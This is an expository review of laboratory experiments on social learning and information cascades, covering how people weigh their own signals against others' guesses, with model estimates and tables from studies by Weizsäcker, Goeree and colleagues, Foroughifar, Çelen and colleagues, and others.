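Part of the bias remains after the correction. In a dataset that shares about 95% of its content with Weizsäcker's, half of participants contradicted their signal when the payoff from doing so was 0.61, or odds of about 1.6:1. Participants contradicted their signal 60% of the time when that was the better choice, and followed it 92% of the time when following was better. Tests on these data reject rational expectations with or without an instrumental variable.

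After the correction, participants earned 87% of the best possible amount when they should have contradicted their signal and 93% when they should have followed it. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues conclude that people are moderately successful at learning from others. But 87% is less impressive than it sounds, because tossing a coin earns 77% of the maximum if the better option wins 65% of the time. The 87% also isn't directly comparable with Weizsäcker's 53%, which seems to be a share of the full prize because random choice scores nearly as well on that measure.

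### Weaker incentives to follow others

Çelen and colleagues raise a different objection. People usually win more often by following their own signal when that is the better choice than by following others when that is better. Suppose a participant sees two guesses of X from neighbours who never err. If the participant draws a white ball, guessing X wins 89% of the time and guessing Y wins 11%. With a black ball, the figures are 67% and 33%, so a mistake lowers the chance of winning by less than half as much. If people are more careless when less is at stake, they will make more mistakes with the black ball even if they weight all the evidence correctly.

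This is a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from the gap between 60% and 92%. It doesn't explain why the share of participants who contradict their signal reaches half only when the payoff from doing so reaches 0.61. Weak incentives can push the share of correct choices down towards one half, but they can't make most people choose the worse option, as most do when that payoff is between 0.5 and 0.61.

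In Weizsäcker's appendix, which nets out the payoff in one estimate, participants were 33 percentage points less likely to make the better choice if most earlier guesses contradicted their signal. This estimate covers guesses from the third onwards, in situations seen more than ten times. The difference fell to 16 points with an instrumented control for the payoff, so weaker incentives may account for about half of it. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues confirm that a significant difference remains with their corrected payoffs.

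### When people should follow their own signal

Datasets pooled from many experiments contain many situations that came up only a few times, which makes the payoffs in those situations hard to estimate. *Do We Follow Private Information when We Should?* (March, Krügel and Ziegelmeyer, 2012) instead uses almost 20,000 observations from a single experiment, in which the tendency to favour one's own signal almost disappeared. One reason may be that the payoff estimates were better. Another may be that participants had far more practice than usual and learned how informative their neighbours' guesses were. In that case, the bias in the pooled data is real but occurs mainly among beginners.

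*Behavioral Social Learning* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2009) lists two opposite mistakes among the regularities of cascade experiments. Participants with weak contrary signals often break short cascades that in theory they should join. The second mistake is naive herding, though the paper does not use that term: participants fail to break long cascades even when their contrary signals are strong enough that in theory they should. If a cascade rests on two balls of precision 2/3, a contrary ball of precision 0.9 makes the other box 69% likely, however many people have joined. People who ignore such a ball may be double counting by treating each guess in the run as separate evidence.

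In Weizsäcker's data, when all earlier guesses agreed, the first few participants mostly followed their own signals, but later ones were fairly quick to follow the others. When earlier guesses were mixed, participants were much less likely to contradict their signal, even when doing so paid. Weizsäcker took this to mean that people learn better from strong, unambiguous evidence. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues attribute the better choices after unanimous guesses to the higher payoff from following them, and find no extra advantage once they hold that payoff constant. Either way, a single average weight on neighbours' guesses may combine too little weight on short runs with too much on long ones.

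### Models of the mistakes

Weizsäcker's test measures how far choices are from optimal, but not why. Another approach is to specify how participants form beliefs and make mistakes, and then find the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable. In the model of Goeree and colleagues, a participant who thinks that X has probability p guesses X with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−λ(2p − 1))).

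If λ is zero, people choose either guess with equal probability, and as λ grows, mistakes become rarer. In this model, called a quantal response equilibrium, everyone correctly anticipates how often the others make mistakes. The estimate of λ from all 8,760 guesses in the long sequences is 6.12, which means that someone who has seen only a ball of precision 2/3 guesses against it 11.5% of the time.

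One extension lets participants overweight their own signal by giving the ball its own updating weight, while the earlier guesses keep the correct weight. Goeree and colleagues estimate the weight on the ball at 2.46. With any weight above 2, a participant with a black ball follows it even after two guesses of X from neighbours who never err, so cascades should start later than the theory predicts. Nöth and Weber also estimate that people overweight their own signals relative to others' choices.

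The model could also fit better because participants expect too many mistakes from their neighbours. Goeree and colleagues estimated one λ for participants' own choices (6.32) and another for the choices they expect from others (4.48), where a lower λ means more mistakes. With these estimates, participants who see a ball of precision 2/3 would guess against it 11% of the time but expect others to do so 18% of the time.

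Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004), in *Limited Depth of Reasoning and Failure of Cascade Formation in the Laboratory*, extended the same idea to a game in which participants could buy a signal for a small fee. If nobody makes mistakes, only the first participant should buy. The second can copy the first guess, because another signal would either agree with it or produce a tie, and so could never improve the decision. The third is then in the same position, as is everyone after. Participants in the experiment bought too many signals.

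Mistakes by neighbours can make buying a ball worthwhile. If balls are right two-thirds of the time and the first participant guesses against theirs in one round out of ten, the second wins 63.3% of the time by copying and 66.7% by buying a ball and following it. A participant who overestimates the error rate will overestimate the value of buying. Kübler and Weizsäcker allowed for a different error rate at each step of reasoning: a participant's own choices, what that participant assumes about neighbours, what neighbours assume about those before them, and so on. Inferences became significantly noisier at the higher steps, and participants seemed to use only short chains of reasoning.

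Goeree and colleagues also tried a model of limited reasoning, the cognitive hierarchy. In this model, some participants guess at random. Others believe that everyone else guesses at random, so they ignore all earlier guesses. The next group believes that the others are a mixture of the first two types, and so on. The average level of reasoning, τ, determines the size of each group. At the estimated τ of 1.91, about 15% of participants guess at random and 28% ignore earlier guesses.

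The table compares these models on the same 8,760 guesses. A log likelihood closer to zero means a better fit. The last column converts the log likelihood into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigned to participants' guesses.

| Model | Estimates | Log likelihood | Typical probability of the actual guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit mistakes, correctly anticipated | λ = 6.12 | −3650 | 65.9% |
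| Logit mistakes, wrongly anticipated | λ = 6.32 for own choices, 4.48 assumed for others | −3636 | 66.0% |
| Logit mistakes and overweighted signals | λ = 4.23, weight 2.46 | −3466 | 67.3% |
| Wrongly anticipated mistakes and overweighted signals | λ = 4.09 for own choices, 4.92 assumed for others, weight 2.59 | −3462 | 67.4% |
| Cognitive hierarchy alone | τ = 1.91 | −3648 | 65.9% |
| Cognitive hierarchy and logit mistakes | τ = 2.54, λ = 13.12 | −3486 | 67.2% |
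| Cognitive hierarchy, logit mistakes and overweighted signals | τ = 2.90, λ = 7.69, weight 1.81 | −3411 | 67.7% |

Allowing for overweighted signals improves the model's fit far more than allowing for wrong beliefs about others' mistakes. Once the model includes overweighting, the assumed λ is no longer below the actual one, and Goeree and colleagues conclude that expectations are approximately rational. That conclusion depends on which alternative models one considers. The cognitive hierarchy with logit mistakes fits almost as well as the model with overweighted signals, and in it the neglect comes entirely from wrong expectations about other people. When a model includes all three features, the weight on the ball falls from 2.46 to 1.81. A participant with the lower weight would join a cascade after two guesses from neighbours who never err.

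### Why choices reveal only a relative weight

A participant who always picks the more likely box compares the log odds from the ball, multiplied by one weight, with the log odds from the guesses, multiplied by another. Doubling or halving both weights never changes which is larger.

| Weight on own ball | Weight on guesses | Belief after own ball alone | Guess after a black ball and two guesses of X |
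|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 59% | Y |
| 1 | 0.4 | 67% | Y |
| 2 | 0.8 | 80% | Y |

Three people who weigh the ball and their neighbours' guesses in the same ratio will make the same choice in every situation, even if the first underuses all evidence, the second uses the ball correctly but neglects neighbours, and the third overweights the ball and slightly underweights the guesses. The estimated weight of 2.46 on the ball is also relative, because Goeree and colleagues fixed the weight on guesses at its correct value. Had they fixed the weight on the ball at 1 instead, the same ratio would have given a weight of about 0.41 on guesses, and the finding would have looked like neglect of neighbours rather than overconfidence in one's own signal. Random mistakes can help distinguish overconfidence from neglect, since a more confident participant should make fewer of them. But λ also determines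 how many mistakes people make, so the answer depends on whether the logit formula is right.

Knowing how much weight participants give their neighbours' guesses would not show whether they overestimate their neighbours' mistakes or discount the guesses for some other reason. Differences between people can also be hard to distinguish from randomness in each person's choices. March and Ziegelmeyer describe a population in which half are Bayesian, a sixth ignore their own signal, a sixth give it a little over twice the correct weight and a sixth a little over three times. After two guesses of X, two thirds of those with a black ball will guess X and one third Y. The same split could arise if everyone were identical and each guessed X with probability 2/3. Watching the same people over many rounds would separate these two cases, but probably not the different reasons for following one's own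 signal against others' guesses. March and Ziegelmeyer expect limited reasoning about others and non-Bayesian weights to produce almost indistinguishable predictions. Asking participants for their beliefs would at least show how large the two weights are, but Goeree and colleagues chose not to, partly because asking creates incentive problems of its own.

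## The same people given a ball and a neighbour's guess

Foroughifar never gives a subject two competing pieces of evidence, which avoids the ambiguity of choices in a cascade. Each subject sees a ball in some rounds and a neighbour's guess in others, so the experiment shows how the same person handles each kind of evidence alone.

Foroughifar ran the experiment at the University of Toronto in December 2019. The paper is still unpublished, and Foroughifar's CV (2026) lists it as a working paper under its original title. Foroughifar's website lists a working paper called *Non-parametric Identification of Posterior and Reasoning Errors in Isolated and Social Environments*, which seems to be the same work.

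### Two tasks for each subject

Each of the 151 subjects completed 21 rounds with a ball and 21 with a neighbour's guess. The contents of the boxes changed from round to round, and the two boxes were not always mirror images. If one box holds ten white balls and the other holds five white and five black, there is a 67% chance that a white ball came from the all-white box, while a black ball must have come from the other. Subjects made more errors when the evidence was inconclusive, as the white ball is here.

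When both boxes held five balls of each colour, neither a ball nor a guess helped identify the box. Foroughifar leaves these rounds out of the analysis, but they are a useful check. Subjects went against the neighbour's guess 48% of the time, so they were not just copying it.

In the ball task, an error means picking the box that the ball makes less likely. In the guess task, it means picking a different box from the neighbour. This counts as an error even though neighbours make mistakes, because a lone guess is still right more often than wrong. Subjects made errors in 4.9% of rounds with a ball and 11.2% of rounds with a guess. The error rate is also higher with a guess when only the task each subject did first is counted, so practice and fatigue don't explain the difference.

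The extra errors in the guess task came mainly from a minority of subjects who went against their neighbours repeatedly, though far from every time. In that task, 54.3% of subjects never went against a neighbour, 10.6% did so once and 35.1% did so more than once. The overall error rate was 11.2%, so the last group must have made about six errors each, on average, in the 20 rounds that count. With a ball, only 17.2% of subjects made more than one error.

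### What subjects know about the neighbour

Foroughifar suspected that subjects make more errors with guesses because they don't know how the neighbour turns a ball into a guess. To test this, Foroughifar ran four versions of the guess task, and each subject took part in one.

| What the subject sees | Subjects | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| A person's guess | 40 | 14.5% |
| A person's guess, age, gender, years of education and whether they have taken a probability or statistics course | 34 | 14.1% |
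| The guess of a computer that always follows its ball | 38 | 9.4% |
| A person's guess and the ball that person saw | 39 | Not significantly different from the ball task |

Learning about the neighbour's background made almost no difference to the overall error rate, but subjects used the information. They went against neighbours who had taken a probability or statistics course 5.8 percentage points less often than against other neighbours, and against women 4.7 points less often than against men. A random slip shouldn't depend on who the neighbour is, so at least some of the errors seem to reflect opinions about neighbours. Those opinions had some basis, since subjects who had taken such a course made fewer errors with balls. But neighbours who haven't taken one are also right far more often than wrong, so the lack of a course doesn't justify picking the other box.

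The instructions told subjects exactly which box the computer would pick for each colour of ball, so its guess gave them the same information as seeing one ball. Errors were 5.1 points lower with the computer's guess than with a person's, a little over half of the 9.6-point gap between the version with a person's guess and the ball task. If uncertainty about the neighbour were the whole explanation, the gap should have closed completely.

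Foroughifar attributes this to some subjects mistrusting the computer, as they wrote in a survey at the end of the session. They may have, but picking the other box makes sense only if a subject thinks the computer is wrong more than half the time. Subjects may instead find it harder to reason from a guess back to a ball than to look at a ball, no matter who is guessing.

The drop of 5.1 points is also less certain than its reported p-value, below 0.01, suggests. Foroughifar reports a p-value of 0.83 for the difference between the versions with and without background information, the figure one gets by treating every round as an independent observation. But when a minority of people make most of the errors, 20 rounds from one person contain much less information than one round from each of 20 people. Foroughifar's regressions imply that error rates in the guess task varied between subjects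 with a standard deviation of about 16 points. With 40 subjects in one group and 38 in the other, the standard error of the difference is about 3.6 points, and chance would produce a difference of 5.1 points or more about one time in six.

The comparison between 4.9% and 11.2% does not have this weakness. It uses all 151 subjects and compares each with themselves. The difference is 6.3 points, and even a cautious calculation gives a standard error of about 1.5 points.

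Showing the neighbour's ball brought errors down to roughly the level of the ball task, which Foroughifar takes to confirm that uncertainty about the neighbour causes the extra errors. The error measure in this version is slightly different because it covers only rounds in which the neighbour's guess agreed with the ball. A subject who sees a neighbour misread a ball is right to pick the other box. Since neighbours seldom err, this restriction probably changes the numbers very little.

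A bigger problem is that showing the ball does much more than remove uncertainty about the neighbour. Subjects no longer have to infer anything from the guess and can ignore it, which turns the task back into the ball task. In every round that counts, the guess also confirms the correct answer. We should therefore expect fewer errors under almost any explanation, even if subjects trust their neighbours completely but find guesses confusing.

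Subjects in Foroughifar's task could have underweighted the neighbour's ball and still made few errors, because someone who gave it half its correct weight would still pick the right box. *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon et al., 2026) found that people discount another person's draws even when they can see all of them.

### Separating beliefs from choices

The probability that subjects state after each choice shows where an error arose. If a subject picks the wrong box and gives it a probability above 50%, the belief was already wrong, which Foroughifar calls a posterior error. If the stated probability is below 50%, the mistake is a choice error, which Foroughifar calls a reasoning error.

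Applying this to every error in both tasks gives four rates. The table also shows what Foroughifar thinks each one contains.

| Stage | After a ball | After a neighbour's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Belief favours the wrong box | 3.1%: updating error | 9.5%: updating error and violated rational expectations |
| Choice contradicts the belief | 1.8%: choice error | 1.8%: choice error |

If updating errors are as common after a guess as after a ball, the other 6.4 points must come from wrong expectations about the neighbour. Choice errors were equally common in both tasks, so the neighbour seems to affect what subjects believe but not how reliably they act on those beliefs.

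"Error" has a narrower meaning here than in most research on updating, because the 6.4 points measure only mistakes large enough to make a subject favour the wrong box. A subject who is 55% sure of a box that deserves 70% has made an updating error in the usual sense but doesn't appear in the table. Overestimating a neighbour's error rate can't on its own make a subject favour the wrong box unless they think the neighbour is wrong more than half the time. An answer of exactly 50%, which a subject might give if they thought the guess was worthless, counts as neither correct nor an error.

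Another difficulty is that subjects report their beliefs after choosing, so a misclick can look like a mistaken belief. If a subject means to pick X, clicks on Y without noticing, and reports being 70% sure of the choice, the data show a 70% belief in Y. A subject who notices the misclick may still prefer to defend it. The true rate of choice errors is therefore probably above 1.8%, and the true rates of mistaken beliefs are probably lower than those in the table. This doesn't affect the 6.4-point increase as long as such misclicks are equally common in both tasks.

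Foroughifar didn't pay subjects for the beliefs they stated in the main experiment. Paying for every belief had made the experiment too long, and Foroughifar worried that tired subjects would make worse choices. At the end of the main experiment, subjects answered some of the questions again for money, under the quadratic scoring rule, and gave similar answers. Foroughifar doesn't rely on this check because subjects had already seen the questions and may not have thought about them afresh. The lack of payment matters less for the split into belief errors and choice errors, which depends only on which side of 50% an answer falls. Subjects who shade their answers towards 50%, or exaggerate their confidence, stay in the same category.

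### The belief curves

Sorting answers by side treats 51% and 99% as the same. To capture such differences, Foroughifar plots the average stated probability against the correct one, with one curve for balls and another for guesses. The method is non-parametric, meaning it assumes no formula for the curve. At each correct probability, it averages the answers from rounds with similar correct probabilities, giving the closest rounds the most weight.

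Perfect Bayesians would produce a straight diagonal line. Both of Foroughifar's curves are flatter because subjects overestimated low probabilities and underestimated high ones. The curve for guesses lies further from the diagonal, and Foroughifar attributes the extra distance to violated rational expectations.

A single updating weight can't describe all of this. Foroughifar's estimate for balls is 0.888, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.872 to 0.903. If a ball proves that the box is X, the log odds are infinite and stay infinite when multiplied by any positive weight, so the formula predicts complete certainty. But subjects' answers varied widely even in these rounds. The formula also applies one weight to all evidence, so a value a little below 1 may be an average of the overreaction to weak signals and underreaction to strong ones that Augenblick and colleagues found.

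Near 100%, the curves are biased downward however subjects behave, because the method can average only over rounds where the correct answer is 100% or lower. Foroughifar sets the width of the averaging window (the bandwidth) at 15 points. If the correct answers were spread evenly along the scale and the weights followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, perfect Bayesians would appear to report 88% when the correct answer was 100%. The real distortion depends on which boxes subjects saw, but it should be much the same for both curves, so the gap between them is better evidence than the shape of either.

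However, part of that gap is not a mistake, because the curve for guesses is based on a comparison between subjects and a Bayesian whose neighbour never errs. Only the part of the gap that exceeds a correct allowance for neighbours' mistakes can violate rational expectations. The error rates in the choice data don't have this problem, because allowing for neighbours' mistakes doesn't change which box is the better bet.

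Foroughifar draws similar curves for the choice stage, showing how often subjects pick a box at each level of stated belief in it. The curves rise gradually, whereas they would jump from zero to one at 50% if people always acted on their beliefs. They are nearly the same for balls and guesses. Foroughifar says the small difference at high confidence may be due to luck or noise.

### How many mistakes subjects expect

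In an appendix, Foroughifar tries to estimate how careless subjects think their neighbours are. The model combines an updating weight with the logit formula from cascade research, replacing λ with 12β, where 12 is the prize in dollars. A higher β means fewer choice errors.

The first step uses only the ball task. The estimate of β is 0.472 with the beliefs that subjects stated, and falls to 0.373 if everyone's beliefs are assumed to be Bayesian, as they often are in analyses of cascade experiments. Ignoring mistaken beliefs therefore makes people's choices look more careless than they are.

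In the second step, Foroughifar uses the beliefs stated after a neighbour's guess, leaving out the version that shows the ball. Foroughifar keeps the updating weight at 0.888 and assumes that subjects expect the same weight of their neighbours. For their stated beliefs to make sense, subjects must then attribute a β of 0.038 to their neighbours. Foroughifar concludes that subjects think their neighbours make more errors than they really do.

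The size of this estimate is hard to believe. According to the formula, people who see a ball of precision 0.7 guess against it about 12% of the time but expect their neighbours to guess against theirs 46% of the time. In the long cascades of Goeree and colleagues, the equivalent figures for a ball of precision 2/3 were 11% and 18%.

The estimate also conflicts with what Foroughifar's subjects did. Suppose one box is all white and the other all black, so that the neighbour's ball leaves no doubt about which box it came from. A subject with the estimated expectations would be only 60% sure that the neighbour's guess was right and, by the model's formula, would go against it 24% of the time. With any other boxes, the subject would go against it more often. In the three versions that the estimate uses, subjects went against the guess about 13% of the time on average.

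Reversed answers may explain part of the result. The estimate minimises squared errors in log odds. On that scale, a subject who reports 1% instead of 99% is off by 9.2, while one who reports 60% instead of 70% is off by 0.44, so a few reversals can outweigh many ordinary answers. The direction of the finding is more credible than its size, since Çelen and colleagues also find that people exaggerate others' errors.

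### Distrust or noisier answers

Foroughifar thinks beliefs probably vary more after a guess because that task involves more uncertainty. But extra variation can push beliefs to the wrong side of 50% without any change in what subjects think of their neighbours on average.

Suppose every ball has a precision of 0.7 and stated beliefs follow a bell curve around some average. The table shows two ways the share of beliefs on the wrong side could rise from 3.1% to 9.5%.

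| Evidence | Average belief in the indicated box | Standard deviation | Beliefs on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 70% | 10.7 points | 3.1% |
| Guess, with noisier answers | 70% | 15.3 points | 9.5% |
| Guess, with more doubt about the neighbour | 64% | 10.7 points | 9.5% |

An average of 64% is expected if subjects think that neighbours err 15% of the time. Moderate distrust can therefore cause reversed beliefs, provided that answers are noisy enough to turn a weak belief into a wrong one. Complete trust with noisier answers would produce the same share of reversed beliefs.

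The averages differ between the two cases, so the belief curves should help distinguish them. The curve is flatter for guesses, which supports distrust, but a minority who mix up the boxes would also flatten it. Both may be happening in the data, since beliefs after a guess were more variable and, on average, further from the correct answer.

Noise that affects everyone equally does not fit the data. If every subject had an 11.2% chance of error in each round, only about 9% would get through 20 rounds without one, compared with the 54.3% who did. Some people must be much more prone to errors than others. They may be confused by the task or hold strange views about their neighbours. The effects of the neighbour's training and gender suggest that views about neighbours play a part, but this evidence comes from only one of the four versions and doesn't show how many of the errors such views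 explain.

### Subtracting one task from the other

Foroughifar measures violated rational expectations as a difference between two tasks, which assumes that everything else stays the same and that the errors add up. Assuming that they add up introduces fairly little error when errors are rare. If updating errors and wrong expectations each reversed beliefs independently, and cancelled out whenever both occurred, wrong expectations would account for reversals in 6.8% of rounds, compared with 6.4% by subtraction.

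The assumption that updating errors are equally common in both tasks is harder to defend. With a guess, subjects must also infer what the neighbour saw from what the neighbour chose, and they can get the probabilities wrong at that extra step. Subjects who had taken a probability or statistics course had error rates 4.0 points lower than others with balls and 6.9 points lower with guesses. If training prevents only updating errors, and these are equally common in both tasks, the two figures should match. The difference is too imprecisely estimated to be conclusive, but it suggests that some of the extra errors may be failures of probability reasoning. Foroughifar reads the regressions differently and concludes that subjects' characteristics can't explain the extra errors.

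Some evidence from elsewhere supports treating the two faults as separate. In *The Errors behind Being Persuaded*, Guan (2024) studied games in which one player decides what information to disclose to another, and asked the receivers for their beliefs at different stages. Their errors in strategic reasoning and in probability were similar in size and largely unrelated. But persuaders have a motive to mislead, which Foroughifar's neighbours did not. Unrelated errors can also both grow when a task becomes harder, and subtracting the error rate of an easier task then leaves too large a remainder.

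The computer's guess is probably a better baseline than the ball, because interpreting it takes the same steps as interpreting a person's guess. Subtracting the error rate for computers' guesses from the rate for people's guesses leaves 5.1 points for uncertainty about people, compared with 9.6 points if one subtracts the error rate for balls. The 5.1 figure could be too low if subjects also distrust computers, and its standard error is about 3.6 points, so the true figure could be zero.

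## What people pay for a neighbour's guess and how accurate they expect it to be

Foroughifar's error rates show distrust of neighbours only when it makes a subject favour the wrong box. Prices can show milder distrust, because someone who expects neighbours to make a few mistakes should pay slightly less for their guesses. Çelen and colleagues therefore asked students to bid for extra balls and for other students' guesses.

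### Bidding for balls and guesses

A hundred students at Xiamen University each played 60 rounds. In each round, a student saw one ball from the selected box, with a precision of 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9, and guessed which box it came from. The student then received 300 tokens and stated the most they would pay for more information. In some rounds, the information was one or three more balls from the same box. In others, it was the first guesses of one or three other students, each of whom had seen a separate ball of the same precision.

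A computer then drew a random price between 0 and 300 tokens. Students who had bid at least that much paid the price, saw the information and could change their guess. Under this procedure, the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, students do best by bidding what the information is worth to them, because the bid determines whether they buy but not what they pay. A correct final guess earned another 300 tokens, though only one randomly chosen round counted for payment.

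Students who expect a neighbour's guess to follow the ball that neighbour saw should pay the same for the guess as for a ball. This holds even for students who dislike risk or are bad at probability, as long as they treat the two kinds of evidence alike.

One extra item is worth nothing to a Bayesian because, as in Kübler and Weizsäcker's game, it can at most produce a tie with the first ball. Three items have value because all three may contradict the first ball. At a precision of 0.6, they raise the chance of winning the 300-token prize from 60% to 64.8%, which adds 14.4 tokens to expected winnings. The table compares these values with the average bids. In sessions with feedback, students learned at the end of each round which box had been selected.

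| Extra items | Precision | Value to a Bayesian | Bid for balls, no feedback | Bid for guesses, no feedback | Bid for balls, feedback | Bid for guesses, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 49 | 40 | 54 | 44 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 51 | 42 | 37 | 34 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 66 | 51 | 28 | 23 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 14.4 | 94 | 74 | 83 | 62 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 28.1 | 97 | 76 | 66 | 53 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 21.6 | 98 | 79 | 35 | 32 |

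On average, students bid less for guesses than for balls in all twelve comparisons. In the six comparisons without feedback, they bid about a fifth less, and every difference was statistically significant. Students who bought information also seemed to respond less to guesses. Their final guess went against their own first ball 22% of the time after they bought balls and 16% of the time after they bought guesses, although this difference is significant only at the 10% level. Some students consistently paid more for guesses than for balls.

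A steady loss of interest over the session can't explain why people bid 20 tokens less for guesses than for balls. The bids for guesses always came six rounds after the matching bids for balls, so a steady decline would have to lower bids by 200 tokens over the session to produce that gap, and the average bid for three balls was only 94.

Feedback brought most bids closer to their Bayesian value and narrowed the gap at the higher precisions. Çelen and colleagues report significant differences in five of the six comparisons with feedback. Their standard errors suggest weaker evidence, since only the gaps for three items at 0.6 and 0.75 would be significant in a simple comparison of the two averages. They found no significant difference in any of the six when they compared the whole distribution of bids.

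### How much of the discount is justified

Students should pay less for other students' guesses if those students make mistakes, and some did make mistakes. Without feedback, 87% of first guesses followed the ball at a precision of 0.6, 96% at 0.75 and 97% at 0.9. With feedback, the figures were 90%, 97% and 99.5%. A Bayesian who knew these rates would discount the guesses by an amount that depends on the precision. The next table shows this discount for three items without feedback.

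| Precision | Value of three balls | Value of three guesses | Justified discount | Actual discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 14.4 | 8.8 | 39% | 21% |
| 0.75 | 28.1 | 24.7 | 12% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 21.6 | 19.7 | 9% | 19% |

At the two higher precisions, students discounted guesses about twice as much as they should have. At a precision of 0.6, they discounted them too little in percentage terms but too much in tokens, with a gap of 20 tokens when only 5.6 was justified.

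Whether to measure the gap in tokens or as a percentage depends on why the bids were so high. Earlier research had found that people misunderstand this bidding method, often bid too much, and react to the range of possible prices. Çelen and colleagues reply that such mistakes should affect bids for balls and guesses alike. That is a good defence of the claim that a gap exists, but it doesn't settle how large the gap is. If students add the same amount to every bid, the gap in tokens is correct and the percentage is too small. If they multiply every bid by the same factor, the percentage is correct and the gap in tokens is too large.

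### A model of random beliefs

To separate justified from excessive discounting, Çelen and colleagues built a model in which people's beliefs are right on average but vary at random. If Bayes' rule gives a box probability p, a student's belief in that box follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve confined to values between 0 and 1:

belief ~ Beta(p/γ, (1 − p)/γ).

The average belief is the Bayesian one, p, and the variance is p(1 − p)γ/(1 + γ). A student with γ = 0 is a perfect Bayesian, and a larger γ means noisier beliefs. Students always pick the box they think is more likely, so they go against their ball only when noise pushes their belief in the other box above 50%. This happens more often when the ball is weak evidence, as it did in the experiment.

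A second parameter, θ, replaces γ in the same formula to describe how noisy a student thinks other people's beliefs are. A student with θ = 0 trusts guesses as much as balls. If θ equals the true γ, the student expects as many mistakes as others make and is justified in discounting their guesses accordingly. Any further discount comes from a θ above γ.

Noise also explains why students in the model pay for a single extra item. After a white ball and a black ball, a Bayesian is at 50%, but a student with noisy beliefs might be 65% sure of one box and think that means a 65% chance of winning. A student who anticipates this will expect to benefit from another ball, even though the true chance is still 50%. But noise can't explain bids above 150 tokens, and some students bid all 300. Çelen and colleagues therefore assume that people also enjoy being right. They estimate that the money and enjoyment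 together are worth about 3.2 times the prize.

The estimated average is 0.162 for γ, which measures the errors students make, and 0.217 for θ, which measures the errors they expect from others. The data clearly reject the hypothesis that students expect no errors from others (θ = 0, p < 0.000001). They also reject, but only just, the hypothesis that students expect no more errors than others make (p = 0.047).

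The table converts γ and θ, which are hard to interpret directly, into approximate error rates, averaged over the estimated differences between students. It also shows the observed share of first guesses that went against the ball across all sessions.

| Precision | Actual error rate | Error rate implied by γ | Error rate expected of others, implied by θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12% | 24% | 26% |
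| 0.75 | 4% | 7% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 1% | 2% |

Students overestimated how often people err by at most about two percentage points relative to the model's estimate. But at the two lower precisions, they expected about twice as many errors as students actually made. The model's estimated error rates are probably too high because γ also has to account for variation in the bids. It is therefore clearer that students overestimated errors than by how much.

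Even the direction depends on what else could lower the price students pay for a guess, which the model uses to estimate θ. A student who finds guesses harder to interpret than balls, or who prefers to work things out alone, will pay less for guesses without expecting more errors. The model has no parameter for either reason, so both would affect its estimate of θ.

### Asking people how accurate others are

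In *Attention and Social Learning*, Dasaratha and He (2026) asked people directly how accurate they expected a neighbour's guess to be, rather than inferring this from prices. They used a task in which accuracy depends on effort. They showed 600 online participants grids of 225 orange and purple balls. A coin toss determined which colour had 115 balls and which had 110, and participants had to work out how the coin had landed. Half of them earned $1.25 for each correct answer and the other half earned 5 cents. The better-paid participants spent about 12 seconds longer on each grid and were right 69% of the time, compared with 63% for the others.

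Another 393 people tried the task and then estimated how accurate the earlier participants had been, earning 50 cents for an estimate within two percentage points of the true figure. They also saw pairs of guesses about the same coin, one from each pay group, and stated the probability of heads. Dasaratha and He used these probabilities to work out how accurate a Bayesian would have to think each group was to give the same answers on average.

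| Pay per correct answer | Actual accuracy | Average estimate | Accuracy implied by use of the guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.25 | 68.9% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| $0.05 | 62.9% | 56.2% | 56.4% |

People underestimated both groups' accuracy by about seven points. In log odds, they gave the better-paid group's guesses 0.61 of the warranted weight and the other group's 0.49. The last two columns are almost identical, so on average people used the guesses much as Bayes' rule requires, given how accurate they expected them to be. This suggests the neglect comes mostly from wrong expectations rather than from an error in updating.

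Dasaratha and He acknowledge that the probabilities alone can't distinguish wrong expectations from non-Bayesian updating, and a habit of answering close to 50% would lower both columns. The standard errors imply that individual estimates were typically 17 to 21 points away from the average, so a fair number of people probably put the earlier participants below 50%, worse than tossing a coin, which looks more like confusion than distrust. People also didn't estimate their own accuracy, so they may have thought the task was harder than it is for everyone, rather than that others were especially unreliable.

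Dasaratha and He emphasise instead that many people miss the effect of pay on accuracy. Only 55% expected the better-paid group to be more accurate, while 19% expected no difference and 25% expected the worse-paid group to do better. Yet the average expected difference in accuracy was 5.7 points, close to the true 6.0.

Noise could produce much of this disagreement. The expected difference varied between people with a standard deviation of 16.5 points. If everyone believed in the same 5.7-point difference and the rest were normally distributed noise, more than a third of people would still rank the groups the wrong way round. Answers about the pairs of conflicting guesses also suggest noise. The better-paid participant's guess was given more weight by 39% of people when it was heads and by 44% when it was tails. Only 22% gave it more weight in both versions, slightly more than the 17% expected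 if the two answers were unrelated. People who did better on the grids themselves were more likely to rank the groups correctly, but this may be only because they answered more carefully.

In another part of the experiment, people studied a grid knowing that they would then see an earlier participant's guess. When that guess contradicted their own, they switched to it 28% of the time if this neighbour was well paid and 22% if badly paid, so they seemed to take pay into account to some extent. They studied the grid for about 32 seconds when the neighbour was well paid and 26 seconds when the neighbour was badly paid, whereas standard models of costly attention predict at least as much effort with the badly paid neighbour. However, people paired with a well-paid neighbour had also earned the higher rate in their own practice rounds, which may have set their level of effort.

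### Neighbours with different tastes

In all these experiments the neighbour wants to be right. Outside the laboratory, a neighbour who turns something down may have bad news about it or may just not like it. Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong (2023), in *Heterogeneous Tastes and Social (Mis)Learning*, studied this with gift cards for seven American businesses, including Amazon, Starbucks and PetSmart. Each card held either $20 or $100 with equal probability. The 229 participants saw a signal about the amount that was correct with probability 0.75, and chose between the card and $30, $40 or $50 in cash. They later saw other participants' choices and stated the probability that each person had received the good signal.

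People took the card after a bad signal only 3% of the time, so taking it was strong evidence of a good signal. Refusing it was much weaker evidence of a bad signal, because people also refused about half the time after a good one. The table shows the average answers next to those of a Bayesian who knows how often people made each choice.

| Cash alternative | Stated, card taken | Correct, card taken | Stated, card refused | Correct, card refused |
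|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 77% | 89% | 29% | 32% |
| $40 | 78% | 97% | 32% | 35% |
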